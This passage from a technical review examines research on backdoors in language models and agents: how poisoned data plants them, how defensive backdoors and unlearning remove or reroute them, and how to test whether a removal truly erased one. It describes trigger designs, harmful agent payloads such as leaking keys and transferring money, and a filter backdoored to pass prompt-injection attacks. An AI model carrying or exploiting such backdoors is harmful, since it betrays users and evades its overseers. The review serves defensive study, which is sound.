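Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists remove an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the model can associate German with either, and it is easier to associate it with the task. The clean lists show the same task without any trace of German, which leaves only the name. Their simple regression model gives the share of the behaviour that the trigger picks up as

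1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, the share is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples. Unrelated clean data have a q of 0 and don't help the backdoor at all. In the experiment, too, replacing the clean lists with general instructions brought the rate of German answers down to 0%.

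The effect on harmful behaviour was smaller. Clarke and colleagues trained the same model on examples of cheating on a task, each with an instruction to cheat. When all the examples were of this kind, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful or hostile if the prompt repeated the instruction. The figure was 15.7% when 80% of the examples were clean, and 4.3% before any training.

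These experiments don't contradict the successes of counter-fine-tuning, because an owner who retrains a suspect model doesn't normally show it the poisoned examples again. They matter to a developer who suspects that part of a dataset is poisoned and hopes to dilute it with clean examples of the same kind. However, Clarke and colleagues also cite work in which the harmless training came after the harmful training. It suppressed bad behaviour on ordinary prompts, but the behaviour returned when a prompt resembled the original training data. Adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* had a similar outcome.

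### Which differences explain the results

The content of the clean data probably best explains why results vary. In Luong and Chen's experiments, full fine-tuning removed less of the backdoor when the clean task was less similar to the poisoned one, although the datasets also differed in size. Cui and colleagues used clean data from the poisoned task itself and got some of the best results. Souly and colleagues needed up to 100,000 examples of general instructions in one experiment, but only about 100 examples in another, where the examples contradicted the payload. The two experiments also used different models and backdoors, but it is hard to attribute a 1,000-fold difference in the number of examples to that alone.

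The amount of training also matters. Plain fine-tuning failed completely in the Fine-mixing study, where it had 64 examples, but did well in several studies with thousands of updates. LoRA and full fine-tuning gave very different results on the same models and data when the poisoned and clean tasks were similar, but both failed when the tasks were very dissimilar.

The effect of how the attacker planted the backdoor is harder to assess, because few studies vary the method while holding the rest constant. The replication of *Sleeper Agents* did, and found that the choice of optimizer could determine whether the backdoor survived. Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors that were stronger at release survived more often. The owner of a downloaded model can't observe which optimizer the attacker used or how strong the backdoor was at release.

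Model size doesn't consistently affect how well a backdoor survives further training. Larger models kept their backdoors better in *Sleeper Agents*, but the smallest model kept its backdoor best in Cui and colleagues' study, and the middle-sized one did in Zhan and colleagues'. For their survey, Li and colleagues tested several defences under uniform conditions and concluded that a defence's success depends on both the model's architecture and its earlier safety training.

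An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether further training removed the backdoor. This is one reason to plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and try to remove both together.

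## Removing an unknown backdoor by unlearning a known one

A defender who knows a backdoor's trigger can usually remove the backdoor by training the model to behave normally when the trigger appears. Researchers call this unlearning. If the defender doesn't know the trigger, they can plant a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then unlearn that one. This may also remove the hidden backdoor if the two share enough internal mechanisms. Unlike ordinary clean training, this method trains the model on prompts that contain a trigger, though not necessarily the hidden backdoor's trigger.

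### Early versions of the idea

The first defensive backdoors stayed active while people used the model. *P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended a 2024 method of this kind called PDB. It trains a model to give relabelled answers whenever the prompt contains a harmless trigger, then adds that trigger to every prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the success rates of six attacks on a film-review classifier from about 100% to between 4 and 11%. The hidden backdoor may remain in the model, because the harmless trigger only has to override it.

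*Backdoor Collapse*, also from 2025, adds the unlearning step. One of its test models began its answers with "Aha" when the prompt contained the attacker's trigger, "Current year: 2024". The researchers trained this model to reply "What can I say" to two triggers of their own, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi". An extra loss term pulled the final-layer representations of these two triggers together. The attacker's trigger then tended to produce the new reply too, although that trigger wasn't in the new training data. Finally, they trained the model to answer correctly when their own triggers were present.

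The old trigger seems to have started using the same mechanism as the new backdoors. Before the researchers added their backdoors, disabling one attention head in the most sensitive layers lowered the old trigger's success rate by 40% on average. Afterwards, doing so lowered the rate by 94%, and the most sensitive layer had moved from layer 18 to layer 4, where the new backdoors were.

Two later studies changed the recipe. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, mixed four defensive backdoors into training data that an attacker had already poisoned, then unlearned them with 128 clean examples. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, used one defensive backdoor with the same payload as the hidden one. The table shows the range of attack success rates across the main tests in each study:

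| Study | Defensive backdoors | Hidden payload | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Backdoor Collapse* | Two, with the same neutral reply | Altered answers about film reviews | 88–100% | 0–9% |
| Kim and Lee | Four, each with its own nonsense words | Insults or refusals | 36–96% | 0–4% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | One, with the hidden payload | Compliance with harmful requests | 55–93% | 0–7% |

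Further training alone doesn't account for these reductions. In *Backdoor Collapse*, plain fine-tuning left average attack success rates of 41%, 90% and 90% on the three models tested. When Iwahana and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests that contained no trigger, three hidden backdoors still worked 24 to 88% of the time, compared with 1 to 7% after their full method.

The method can succeed or fail depending on the choice of defensive backdoors. Kim and Lee tried different numbers of triggers on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With two or four triggers, all four attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. With one, an attack triggered by sentence structure still succeeded 99% of the time, and with six, the four attacks succeeded 39 to 97% of the time. They suggest that too many triggers teach the model to respond specially to anything unusual.

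The payload can matter too. Iwahana and colleagues found that unlearning a backdoor that made the model insult the user barely affected one that made it comply with harmful requests. They conclude that backdoors share mechanisms only when their payloads are of the same kind. A matching payload may also help because the unlearning data then directly train the model to refuse harmful requests that contain something strange. Either way, the defender would need a good idea of what the hidden backdoor does. But a matching payload can't always be necessary, because the nonsense words in Kim and Lee's study were unrelated to insults or refusals.

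### Erased, rerouted, partial or persistent

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what happens to the hidden backdoor. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B as an agent that uses tools for banking, office work and everyday tasks. The triggers were the user's location, a range of IP addresses, the language of the request, or a formal writing style. The seven payloads included deleting a folder of login keys, emailing an outsider and transferring money.

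The training examples also taught the agent to announce the trigger, for example with "Language trigger detected!", before carrying out the payload and returning to the user's task. The announcement lets the researchers measure separately whether the agent recognises a trigger and whether it executes the payload.

In each of 115 experiments, they planted a hidden backdoor and then a defensive one with a different trigger and a different payload. They describe the defensive response as benign, but its payload came from the same list of harmful actions. A real defender would choose a harmless one. The table shows what had happened to the hidden backdoor before any unlearning:

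| Outcome | Experiments | Behaviour when the hidden trigger appears |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | Old payload below 5%, trigger mostly unannounced |
| Rerouted | 19 | Old payload at most 5%, trigger still announced at least half the time |
| Partial | 10 | Between the other outcomes |
| Persistent | 15 | Old payload at least 50% |
| No result | 15 | The defensive backdoor failed to install |

The paper's headline figure of about 56% erased is therefore based only on the 100 experiments in which the defensive backdoor worked. Across all 115 experiments, the figure is 49%.

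In rerouting, the hidden backdoor's trigger activates the payload of the backdoor the defender added. Suppose the hidden backdoor makes the agent send out a private file when the user writes in Chinese, and the defender adds one that makes it transfer money when the user writes in Japanese. After rerouting, the attacker's trigger still works, but a request in Chinese makes the agent transfer money instead of sending the file.

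The count of 19 overstates how common this full takeover was, because the old trigger produced the new payload at least half the time in only eight of those models. The count also leaves out some models in the erased group that no longer announced the old trigger but still responded to it with the new payload. "Erased" at this stage means that the old payload is gone, though the trigger may still have an effect.

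The hidden backdoor never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages or two locations. Among the rerouted models, full takeover occurred in six of ten with triggers of the same type and two of nine with triggers of different types, though this difference could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the announcement, which is the same for every trigger of a type. If the defensive training changes what follows "Language trigger detected!", it changes the response to Chinese as well as Japanese. Real attackers have no reason to make an agent announce its trigger, so their backdoors might not follow this pattern.

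For eight pairs of backdoors, the researchers also checked whether installing the second changed the same weights as installing the first. Of the 50,000 weights that changed most each time, between 0.2% and 9.4% were the same, and both extremes came from rerouted models. Eight pairs are too few to predict from these figures whether a hidden backdoor will survive.

### Unlearning the defensive backdoor

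Huang and colleagues then trained the agent to unlearn the defensive backdoor, using one of two objectives. The first taught the agent to do the user's task without mentioning the trigger. The second taught it to announce the trigger, decline the payload and continue with the user's task. The rate of the hidden payload fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the first objective and 14 of 18 with the second. The first objective lowered the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points.

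These results probably overstate how well unlearning works against persistent backdoors, because the 40 runs overrepresent hidden backdoors that had not persisted through the first step. Huang and colleagues also don't compare the procedure with the same amount of clean training. Clean training alone greatly weakened the backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents.

The second objective separates recognising a trigger from obeying it. In all three models checked for this, the agent still announced the defender's trigger every time but almost never executed the payload. Because the training explicitly taught this combination, the result shows that a model can recognise a trigger without obeying it, not that it would do so without being taught. The rerouted models are better evidence of that, because nobody had trained them to keep announcing the hidden trigger while dropping its payload.

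The researchers used the J-lens to look for traces of a removed backdoor in an agent that had transferred money when the user connected from certain IP addresses. After unlearning, the agent ignored the trigger and did the user's task, but words related to the trigger were still among the ten strongest readouts in some intermediate layers. These words suggest that unlearning left part of the original training in place. They don't establish that the agent still recognised the trigger, because such words had also been prominent before unlearning when the IP address was harmless.

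### Several hidden backdoors in one model

An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors together. Huang and colleagues trained agents with two to four backdoors each, then added a single defensive backdoor, which erased the old backdoor in only 28 of 78 cases (36%). The additional surviving backdoors were mostly rerouted or partial. Unlearning the defensive backdoor brought the old payload below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

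In another test, the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers and unlearned that backdoor. This brought the other backdoors in the same model below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. The method cleared every other backdoor in the models with three, but failed in six of 36 cases in the models with four. Unlearning the IP trigger helped least, and in one model French still triggered a money transfer every time afterwards. An auditor who has found and removed one trigger therefore can't assume that the model has no others.

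The source of the attacker's training examples may also affect whether a backdoor survives. The researchers took five hidden backdoors that had survived the defensive training particularly well, with attack success rates of 54 to 77%, and replanted them using examples from Qwen3.7-Max instead of Kimi-K2.5. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the defensive training erased four of the five. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers chose the best survivors, some of which may have survived by luck and would have done worse in any second trial.

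### Unlearning one of eight backdoors

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied how removal spreads between backdoors that are already in a model. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors in four classes:

| Class | Payloads |
|---|---|
| Language | Continue in French; continue in German |
| Sentiment | Describe something positive; describe something negative |
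| Fixed sentence | "MY NAME IS BOB"; "MY NAME IS ALICE" |
| Letter case | Write in capitals; write in lower case |

Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French. To unlearn a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text. They inserted the trigger into 1% of the samples (about 200) and left the text after it unchanged. The backdoors still worked after the same training without triggers, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the results.

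In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, and the effect was mostly mutual. The fixed sentences were much harder to remove indirectly. They still appeared almost every time after the researchers unlearned backdoors from other classes, and even unlearning one of the two sentences didn't reliably remove the other.

Bouger and colleagues wanted to know whether removal spreads when two kinds of unlearning change the model in similar ways. For each attention head and MLP, they measured how far its activity on triggered prompts moved during unlearning:

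d(c) = average over prompts of the cosine distance between component c's activity before and after

They then compared two unlearning runs on the same prompts with the Cross Activation Shift Distance, or CASD:

CASD = sum over components of |d₁(c) − d₂(c)|

Suppose a model has three components and the prompts contain the French trigger. Unlearning French moves the components by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, unlearning German moves them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and unlearning "Bob" moves them by 0, 0.1 and 0. The CASD from French is 0.2 for German and 0.7 for "Bob", so German should be the better substitute.

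The measurements fit this idea. Across the six models, the rank correlation between CASD and the remaining attack success rate was between 0.70 and 0.95, where 1 would mean they always rise and fall together. There appeared to be a threshold. In Llama 3.1 8B, the French backdoor kept working until CASD fell to about 300, and then its success rate dropped sharply.

The correlation doesn't prove that similar changes cause the removal to spread. Once a model stops switching to French, its activity on prompts with the French trigger will resemble that of a model trained to ignore the trigger, so a low CASD may partly result from the removal. CASD also measures how far each component moved, but not in which direction. A defender can't use it to predict whether an unknown backdoor will disappear, because computing it requires the hidden trigger.

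### When removal spreads

The two studies seem to disagree about what determines whether unlearning one backdoor also removes others. Huang and colleagues found that the type of trigger mattered, but saw no pattern in whether the payload concerned banking, office work or everyday tasks. In Bouger and colleagues' experiments, the triggers all had the same form, and the results depended on the payload. One possible explanation is that Huang and colleagues' payloads were more alike than they look. Each made the agent announce a trigger, run a fixed task and return to the user's request, so training the agent out of that routine for one trigger could weaken it for all of them. Bouger and colleagues' payloads, a fixed sentence and a change of language, have less in common.

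Removing one backdoor can weaken another even when their triggers have different forms. Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger of the positive-sentiment backdoor with ten owl emoji. Unlearning this backdoor noticeably weakened the French backdoor, but unlearning the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. They tested only this pair. More triggered examples and a higher learning rate made removal spread further.

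The studies also tested different situations. Bouger and colleagues propose adding a defensive backdoor to a suspect model and then unlearning it, but they only unlearned backdoors that were already there. This is closer to Huang and colleagues' test with a known attacker's trigger than to the 115 experiments. Bouger and colleagues came closest to the defender's situation with the Gaperon models, where unlearning a lower-case backdoor they had added weakened the French and German backdoors from pre-training. Removal can therefore spread between backdoors from different stages of training.

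Huang and colleagues used one model, one test environment and one unlearning schedule, so their success rates may not carry over to other agents. In both studies, researchers or developers had openly planted the hidden backdoors, and none was designed to survive this defence. Iwahana and colleagues and Bouger and colleagues both point out that an attacker could try to build a backdoor that affects the model's activity differently from the backdoors a defender is likely to plant. Someone who applies the method to a downloaded model can check that their own trigger no longer works, but they cannot check whether the hidden trigger still activates the attacker's payload or now activates their own.

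## Testing whether a backdoor is erased or only suppressed

The usual way to test a backdoor removal is to add the known trigger to some prompts and count how often the payload appears. If it never appears, the removal may have erased the backdoor, including the mechanism that produces the payload, or it may have only suppressed the backdoor, leaving that mechanism in place but keeping the payload from appearing during the test.

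The count can also mislead when it comes from few prompts. Many of the tests in *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) used 12 prompts, and a count of zero out of 12 is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%.

A low attack success rate may also reflect the particular backdoor more than the removal method. *TARE* (2026) applied one fine-tuning defence to two sets of backdoors. The average attack success rate afterwards was 1.5% on the set from BackdoorBench, a standard benchmark, and 36.9% on the paper's own set. Another defence, which repairs a model by making it imitate a cleaned "teacher", at first removed none of 14 backdoors. The teacher was still backdoored, and with a better one the defence removed 13.

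Stronger tests involve varying the trigger, trying to teach the model the backdoor again, looking for the trigger inside the model, or comparing weight changes before removal with those during it. All but the last require a known trigger, so researchers mainly use them to judge removal methods on backdoors they planted themselves.

### Near-variants of the trigger

Training a model to ignore one phrase may leave it responding to similar phrases. To know which ones to try, a tester needs to know what the model learned to recognise. Lelle studied this on the prompt-injection filter described earlier, which labels an attack as benign when it follows "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Lelle put 42 different prefixes in front of the attacks and measured how often the filter let them through:

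| Prefix | 15 poisoned examples | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| The trigger with other capitals, spacing or punctuation | 20% | 98% | 100% |
| Another RFC, with a section number | 16% | 92% | 96% |
| An RFC without a section number | 11% | 81% | 90% |
| Another standard, with a section number | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| A section number alone | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 3% | 3% |

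The filter learned to recognise "RFC" followed by a number. Lelle had expected it to learn a more general pattern, a technical authority followed by a section number. Almost any RFC worked, but a tester who tried "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1" would have seen little effect.

The right variants to test are hard to guess. A Llama model trained on the same trigger responded to the word "per" instead. It let through 90% of attacks when the prefix began with "per" and 5% when it didn't. With the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the backdoor still worked with a different verb or ending, but not with different capitalization, and no other category of prefix set it off. A tester therefore has to vary each part of the trigger separately.

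Lelle tested intact backdoors, so the experiment shows which variants to try after a removal but not whether they would still work. Fu and Gao tested variants after a removal, using a code comment as the trigger and a command that downloads and runs a script as the payload. Before the removal, a small Qwen model produced the command on 70% of 1,000 prompts, which combined 50 new instructions with 20 different endings. Afterwards, it produced the command on none of them, but it still failed the relearning test described below.

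If a model doesn't respond to phrases similar to its trigger, that is also only weak evidence that it won't respond to the exact trigger. Adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*, for example, could make a model respond only to closer matches of its trigger.

Other inputs may reach the payload without resembling the trigger at all. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, looked for such inputs in image classifiers. They averaged the model's internal features over triggered and clean images and took the difference as a direction d. They then searched for a small change to each image that maximises

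−(loss for the attacker's label) + β · (features · d)

where β sets how strongly the search follows the direction. Two defences had lowered the attack success rate of the original triggers on one dataset to between 7% and 21%, where guessing gives 10%. The optimised images still received the attacker's label 63 to 87% of the time.

Some of these images may be ordinary adversarial examples, which fool models that have no backdoor. On that dataset, a search that didn't use the direction d also succeeded at least 94% of the time on one type of backdoored classifier, given the same limit on pixel changes. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) found that the first version of their search also fooled clean models, so they added a penalty for changes that did so. Running the search on a model that never had the backdoor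 is therefore an essential control.

Some defences resist optimised triggers better than others. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports that its method kept the success rate of these triggers below 50% in half of the settings tested.

### Relearning from a few poisoned examples

If the backdoor is only suppressed, training on a few poisoned examples should be enough to restore it. The result is hard to interpret without testing a model that never had the backdoor, because that model can learn it too.

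Min and colleagues made this comparison on image classifiers. They retrained repaired models for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. The attack success rate had been very low after the repairs, but retraining brought it back to about 82% and 85% on average for two leading defences. The rate stayed low for clean models and for models repaired with the real trigger and correct labels. The latter result shows that a removal can pass the test.

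That last result is hard to reconcile with the findings of Abad and colleagues, who repaired models in the same way and found that optimised images often still worked. Either the two tests detect different remnants of the backdoor, or the optimised images worked because of ordinary weaknesses in the models.

Fu and Gao brought the relearning test to LoRA adapters. Their basic removal method measures how each of the adapter's outputs changes when a suffix is added to the prompt, finds the strongest direction of that change, and removes it from the adapter's matrix B in the same way that abliteration removes the refusal direction. They then merged the edited adapter into Qwen2.5-0.5B, attached a new adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. The loss in the last column measures how badly the model predicted the poisoned answers during the first pass:

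| Starting model | Attack success before | After one pass | After two passes | Loss in first pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Clean adapter, trained on 1,000 harmless examples | 0% | 0% | 42% | 3.02 |
| Backdoored adapter, one direction removed | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Backdoored adapter, six directions removed from both A and B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.98 |
| The same, with directions from a clean adapter added | 0% | 0% | 25% | 2.65 |

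The model with one direction removed had passed every test with the trigger and its variants, but training it once on five examples restored the backdoor completely. The clean adapter serves as a control because it had learned to give short answers containing commands, which resemble the payload. It acquired the backdoor more slowly than the base model did, so familiarity with the format doesn't explain why the backdoor returned so quickly in the edited model.

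After two passes, however, the backdoor was as strong in the base model as in the edited one. A tester who measured only at that point would have missed the earlier difference between them. Without the base model for comparison, a tester would have blamed the removal for the backdoor, even though any model would acquire it from the same training.

The bottom row also shows how a removal might pass without erasing more. Clean training makes a model harder to poison, and the added directions import some of that resistance. Slow relearning can therefore come from a new obstacle as well as from the absence of the old machinery. (The advantage over the clean adapter is probably noise. It amounts to two prompts out of 12, and on a larger test the rates were 43% and 42%.)

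Fu and Gao also tested the direction-removal method of Kim and colleagues, which had worked well on Gemma. In this test, it left an attack success rate of 27.5% across the different endings, even before relearning. The method protects directions that the model needs for ordinary work. In an adapter with only eight dimensions per matrix, the backdoor overlapped heavily with the ordinary task, so protecting the task also preserved much of the backdoor.

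Two other studies report removals that resist relearning better. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), models repaired by pruning regained a high attack success rate after as few as 50 poisoned examples, while the paper's own method slowed the return. The experiment compared defences with one another and with an unrepaired model, but not with a model that never had the backdoor, so it is unclear whether the attacker had to start from scratch. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compared its method with an idealised removal, and the method came close to it on image classifiers. Min and colleagues' defence did well against some conventional backdoors but not against those designed to resist removal.

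### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

An influential explanation for quick relearning is that fine-tuning rarely deletes anything. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) proposes that it usually adds a "wrapper", a small change that redirects an ability the model already had.

In their main experiment, a small transformer learned to count how often a letter such as "a" occurs in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count "b", using strings in which there was always one more "b" than "a". The model could solve the new task by counting "a" and adding one. The fine-tuned model seemed to have lost its ability to count "a", but when the fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability.

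They also fine-tuned models that wrote children's stories to stop including plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. The fairest comparison is between two models that both started with twists in 12% of their stories. One had learned to write twists in pre-training and then been fine-tuned out of it, at the higher of two learning rates. The other had never seen any:

| Training steps | Twists learned, then removed | Twists never learned |
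|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

These percentages are all close to multiples of a sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories. The training loss is stronger evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models but never fell as far in the model pre-trained without twists. Some of the other removals had barely worked in the first place, leaving twists in up to 69% of stories.

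Later work supports the idea that seemingly removed behaviour often survives. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers forget particular training examples, which lowered accuracy on those examples to about 50%. Further training on only the remaining examples raised that accuracy to nearly 100%. A model that had never seen the forgotten examples stayed at 50%.

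But further training may do more than add a wrapper. Jain and colleagues found that higher learning rates changed the underlying ability more, and the models that Min and colleagues repaired with the real trigger didn't relearn the backdoor quickly. The wrapper experiments also concern abilities acquired in pre-training. A backdoor planted by fine-tuning may itself be a wrapper, which further training could either remove or cover with another.

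### Traces of the trigger inside the model

Researchers can check directly whether the mechanism behind a behavior remains in the model. Jain and colleagues took the models that no longer wrote twists and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on their internal activity. In the models fine-tuned at the lower learning rate, the probe could still detect twists almost as well as before.

A probe can pick up information that the model itself doesn't use, so a trace is more convincing if it predicts what the model will do. Fu and Gao have the best evidence of this kind. For a prompt with internal input z, and the same prompt with the trigger giving z′, they measured

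leftover response = BA·z′ − BA·z

which is the part of the adapter's output that the trigger still changes. They removed one more direction from both A and B in each of six rounds, and ran the relearning test after every round:

| Rounds of removal | Leftover response, compared with the original | Attack success after one pass of relearning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 100% |
| 2 | 37% | 100% |
| 3 | 28% | 75% |
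| 4 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 17% | 8% |
| 6 | 12% | 0% |

The adapter also shrank in every round, which could have explained the result instead. To rule this out, Fu and Gao scrambled the backdoored adapter so that it kept its full size but no longer responded to the trigger in the same way. After one pass, its attack success rate was 0%. When they instead added random noise to the backdoored adapter, its size more than doubled and the rate was 100%. The adapter's response to the trigger, not its size, therefore predicted relearning.

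Fu and Gao's suggested threshold of roughly 20% comes from edits to an adapter on one small model, with 12 test prompts per round. It may not hold elsewhere, and counter-fine-tuning might leave different traces from adapter edits.

Other traces are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues found words related to the trigger in the middle layers of an agent that no longer responded to the trigger, and Khilar's weight signature remained after the backdoor stopped working. A trace may have no effect, and a tester who finds no trace may have looked in the wrong layer.

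### Whether the later change undoes the earlier one

The weights offer a test that doesn't need the trigger. An owner who counter-fine-tunes a suspect has three versions of every matrix: the base model's, the suspect's and the final one. Let D be the change from the base model to the suspect, and C the change that counter-fine-tuning adds. The total change is D + C, and its size follows from

‖D + C‖² = ‖D‖² + ‖C‖² + 2‖D‖‖C‖ cos θ

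where θ is the angle between the two changes, treating each matrix as one long vector. Suppose both have norm 4:

| Relation between the changes | cos θ | Norm of the total | Share of D undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| C reverses D exactly | −1 | 0 | 100% |
| C partly opposes D | −0.5 | 4 | 50% |
| C is at right angles to D | 0 | √32 ≈ 5.7 | 0% |

The last column is the size of the part of C that points directly against D, divided by the norm of D. In the bottom row, the attacker's change is still there in full, and another has been added to it. In the middle row, the total change has the same norm as the original change, even though counter-fine-tuning has undone half of the original, so the norm of the total isn't enough to show how much was undone.

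No published study appears to have compared, layer by layer, the weight changes from counter-fine-tuning a language model with those that installed its backdoor. The closest measurements concern other behaviours. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) found a cosine of 0.011 between an update meant to remove reasoning behaviour and the fine-tuning that came before it, so the two were almost at right angles. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared weight changes across whole models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. Unlearning and later fine-tuning on an ordinary task moved the weights in opposite directions, and the fine-tuning moved a conventionally unlearned model back towards its state before unlearning.

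For backdoors there is indirect evidence. Luong and Chen found that clean LoRA adapters were much weaker than the weights they were added to, which makes a full reversal unlikely, but they didn't compare the adapters with the attacker's change. Min and colleagues studied the straight line between a repaired classifier and its backdoored version:

W(t) = (1 − t) · W(repaired) + t · W(backdoored)

They found that classifiers which relearned quickly hadn't moved far enough from the backdoored model along this path. Siddiqui et al. also found that the distance between the original and unlearned weights helped predict resistance to relearning. But distance alone doesn't guarantee resistance, since Fu and Gao's noise must have moved the adapter by about twice its own size, and the backdoor still came back after one pass.

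The angle can also be misleading, because D usually contains more than the backdoor. Suppose D has norm 4, and the backdoor is a component of norm 1, at right angles to everything else the fine-tuning taught. A perfect removal would subtract only that component. The cosine between this change and D would be −0.25, the norm of the total would fall only from 4 to 3.9, and the share of D undone would be 6%. An auditor could easily mistake this for a failed removal. A large reversal, on the other hand, could have undone the useful skills and left the backdoor in place.

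Unrelated changes to a large matrix are almost always nearly perpendicular to each other, so even a small negative cosine may be meaningful. Researchers could test this by giving a control model the same counter-fine-tuning and comparing the angles in each layer. If they know the trigger, they could also check whether the response to it disappears in the same layers where C opposes D.

### When suppression may be enough

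An owner may reasonably argue that the difference between erasing and suppressing a backdoor doesn't matter if the payload never appears in use. Min and colleagues concede that relearning isn't a realistic attack, since an outsider can't normally change the weights of someone else's model. Fu and Gao's results also support the owner's argument. An attacker who could train the model on five poisoned examples could backdoor the clean base model in two passes, only one more than the suppressed model needs.

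The reply is weaker if the owner intends to keep training the model. Siddiqui and colleagues recovered forgotten examples without using any of them, and in another study ordinary fine-tuning undermined the unlearning of hazardous knowledge. Neither study involved backdoors, and in the clean-training experiments described earlier, backdoors mostly weakened or stayed the same. Harmless training could plausibly revive a suppressed backdoor, but there is little evidence that it does.

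Compressing a model can also change how a backdoor behaves. In Fu and Gao's tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the payload appeared after 7% of the different endings at 16-bit precision and 34% at 4-bit precision. Removing one direction brought both rates to zero, so in this case compression did not undo the suppression.

A realistic test would therefore make whatever changes the owner plans for the repaired model, such as compression or fine-tuning on their own data, and then try the trigger and its variants again. This test works only if the trigger is known. If the model passes and its weights will not change further, the owner may have little reason to care whether the backdoor is erased or only suppressed.
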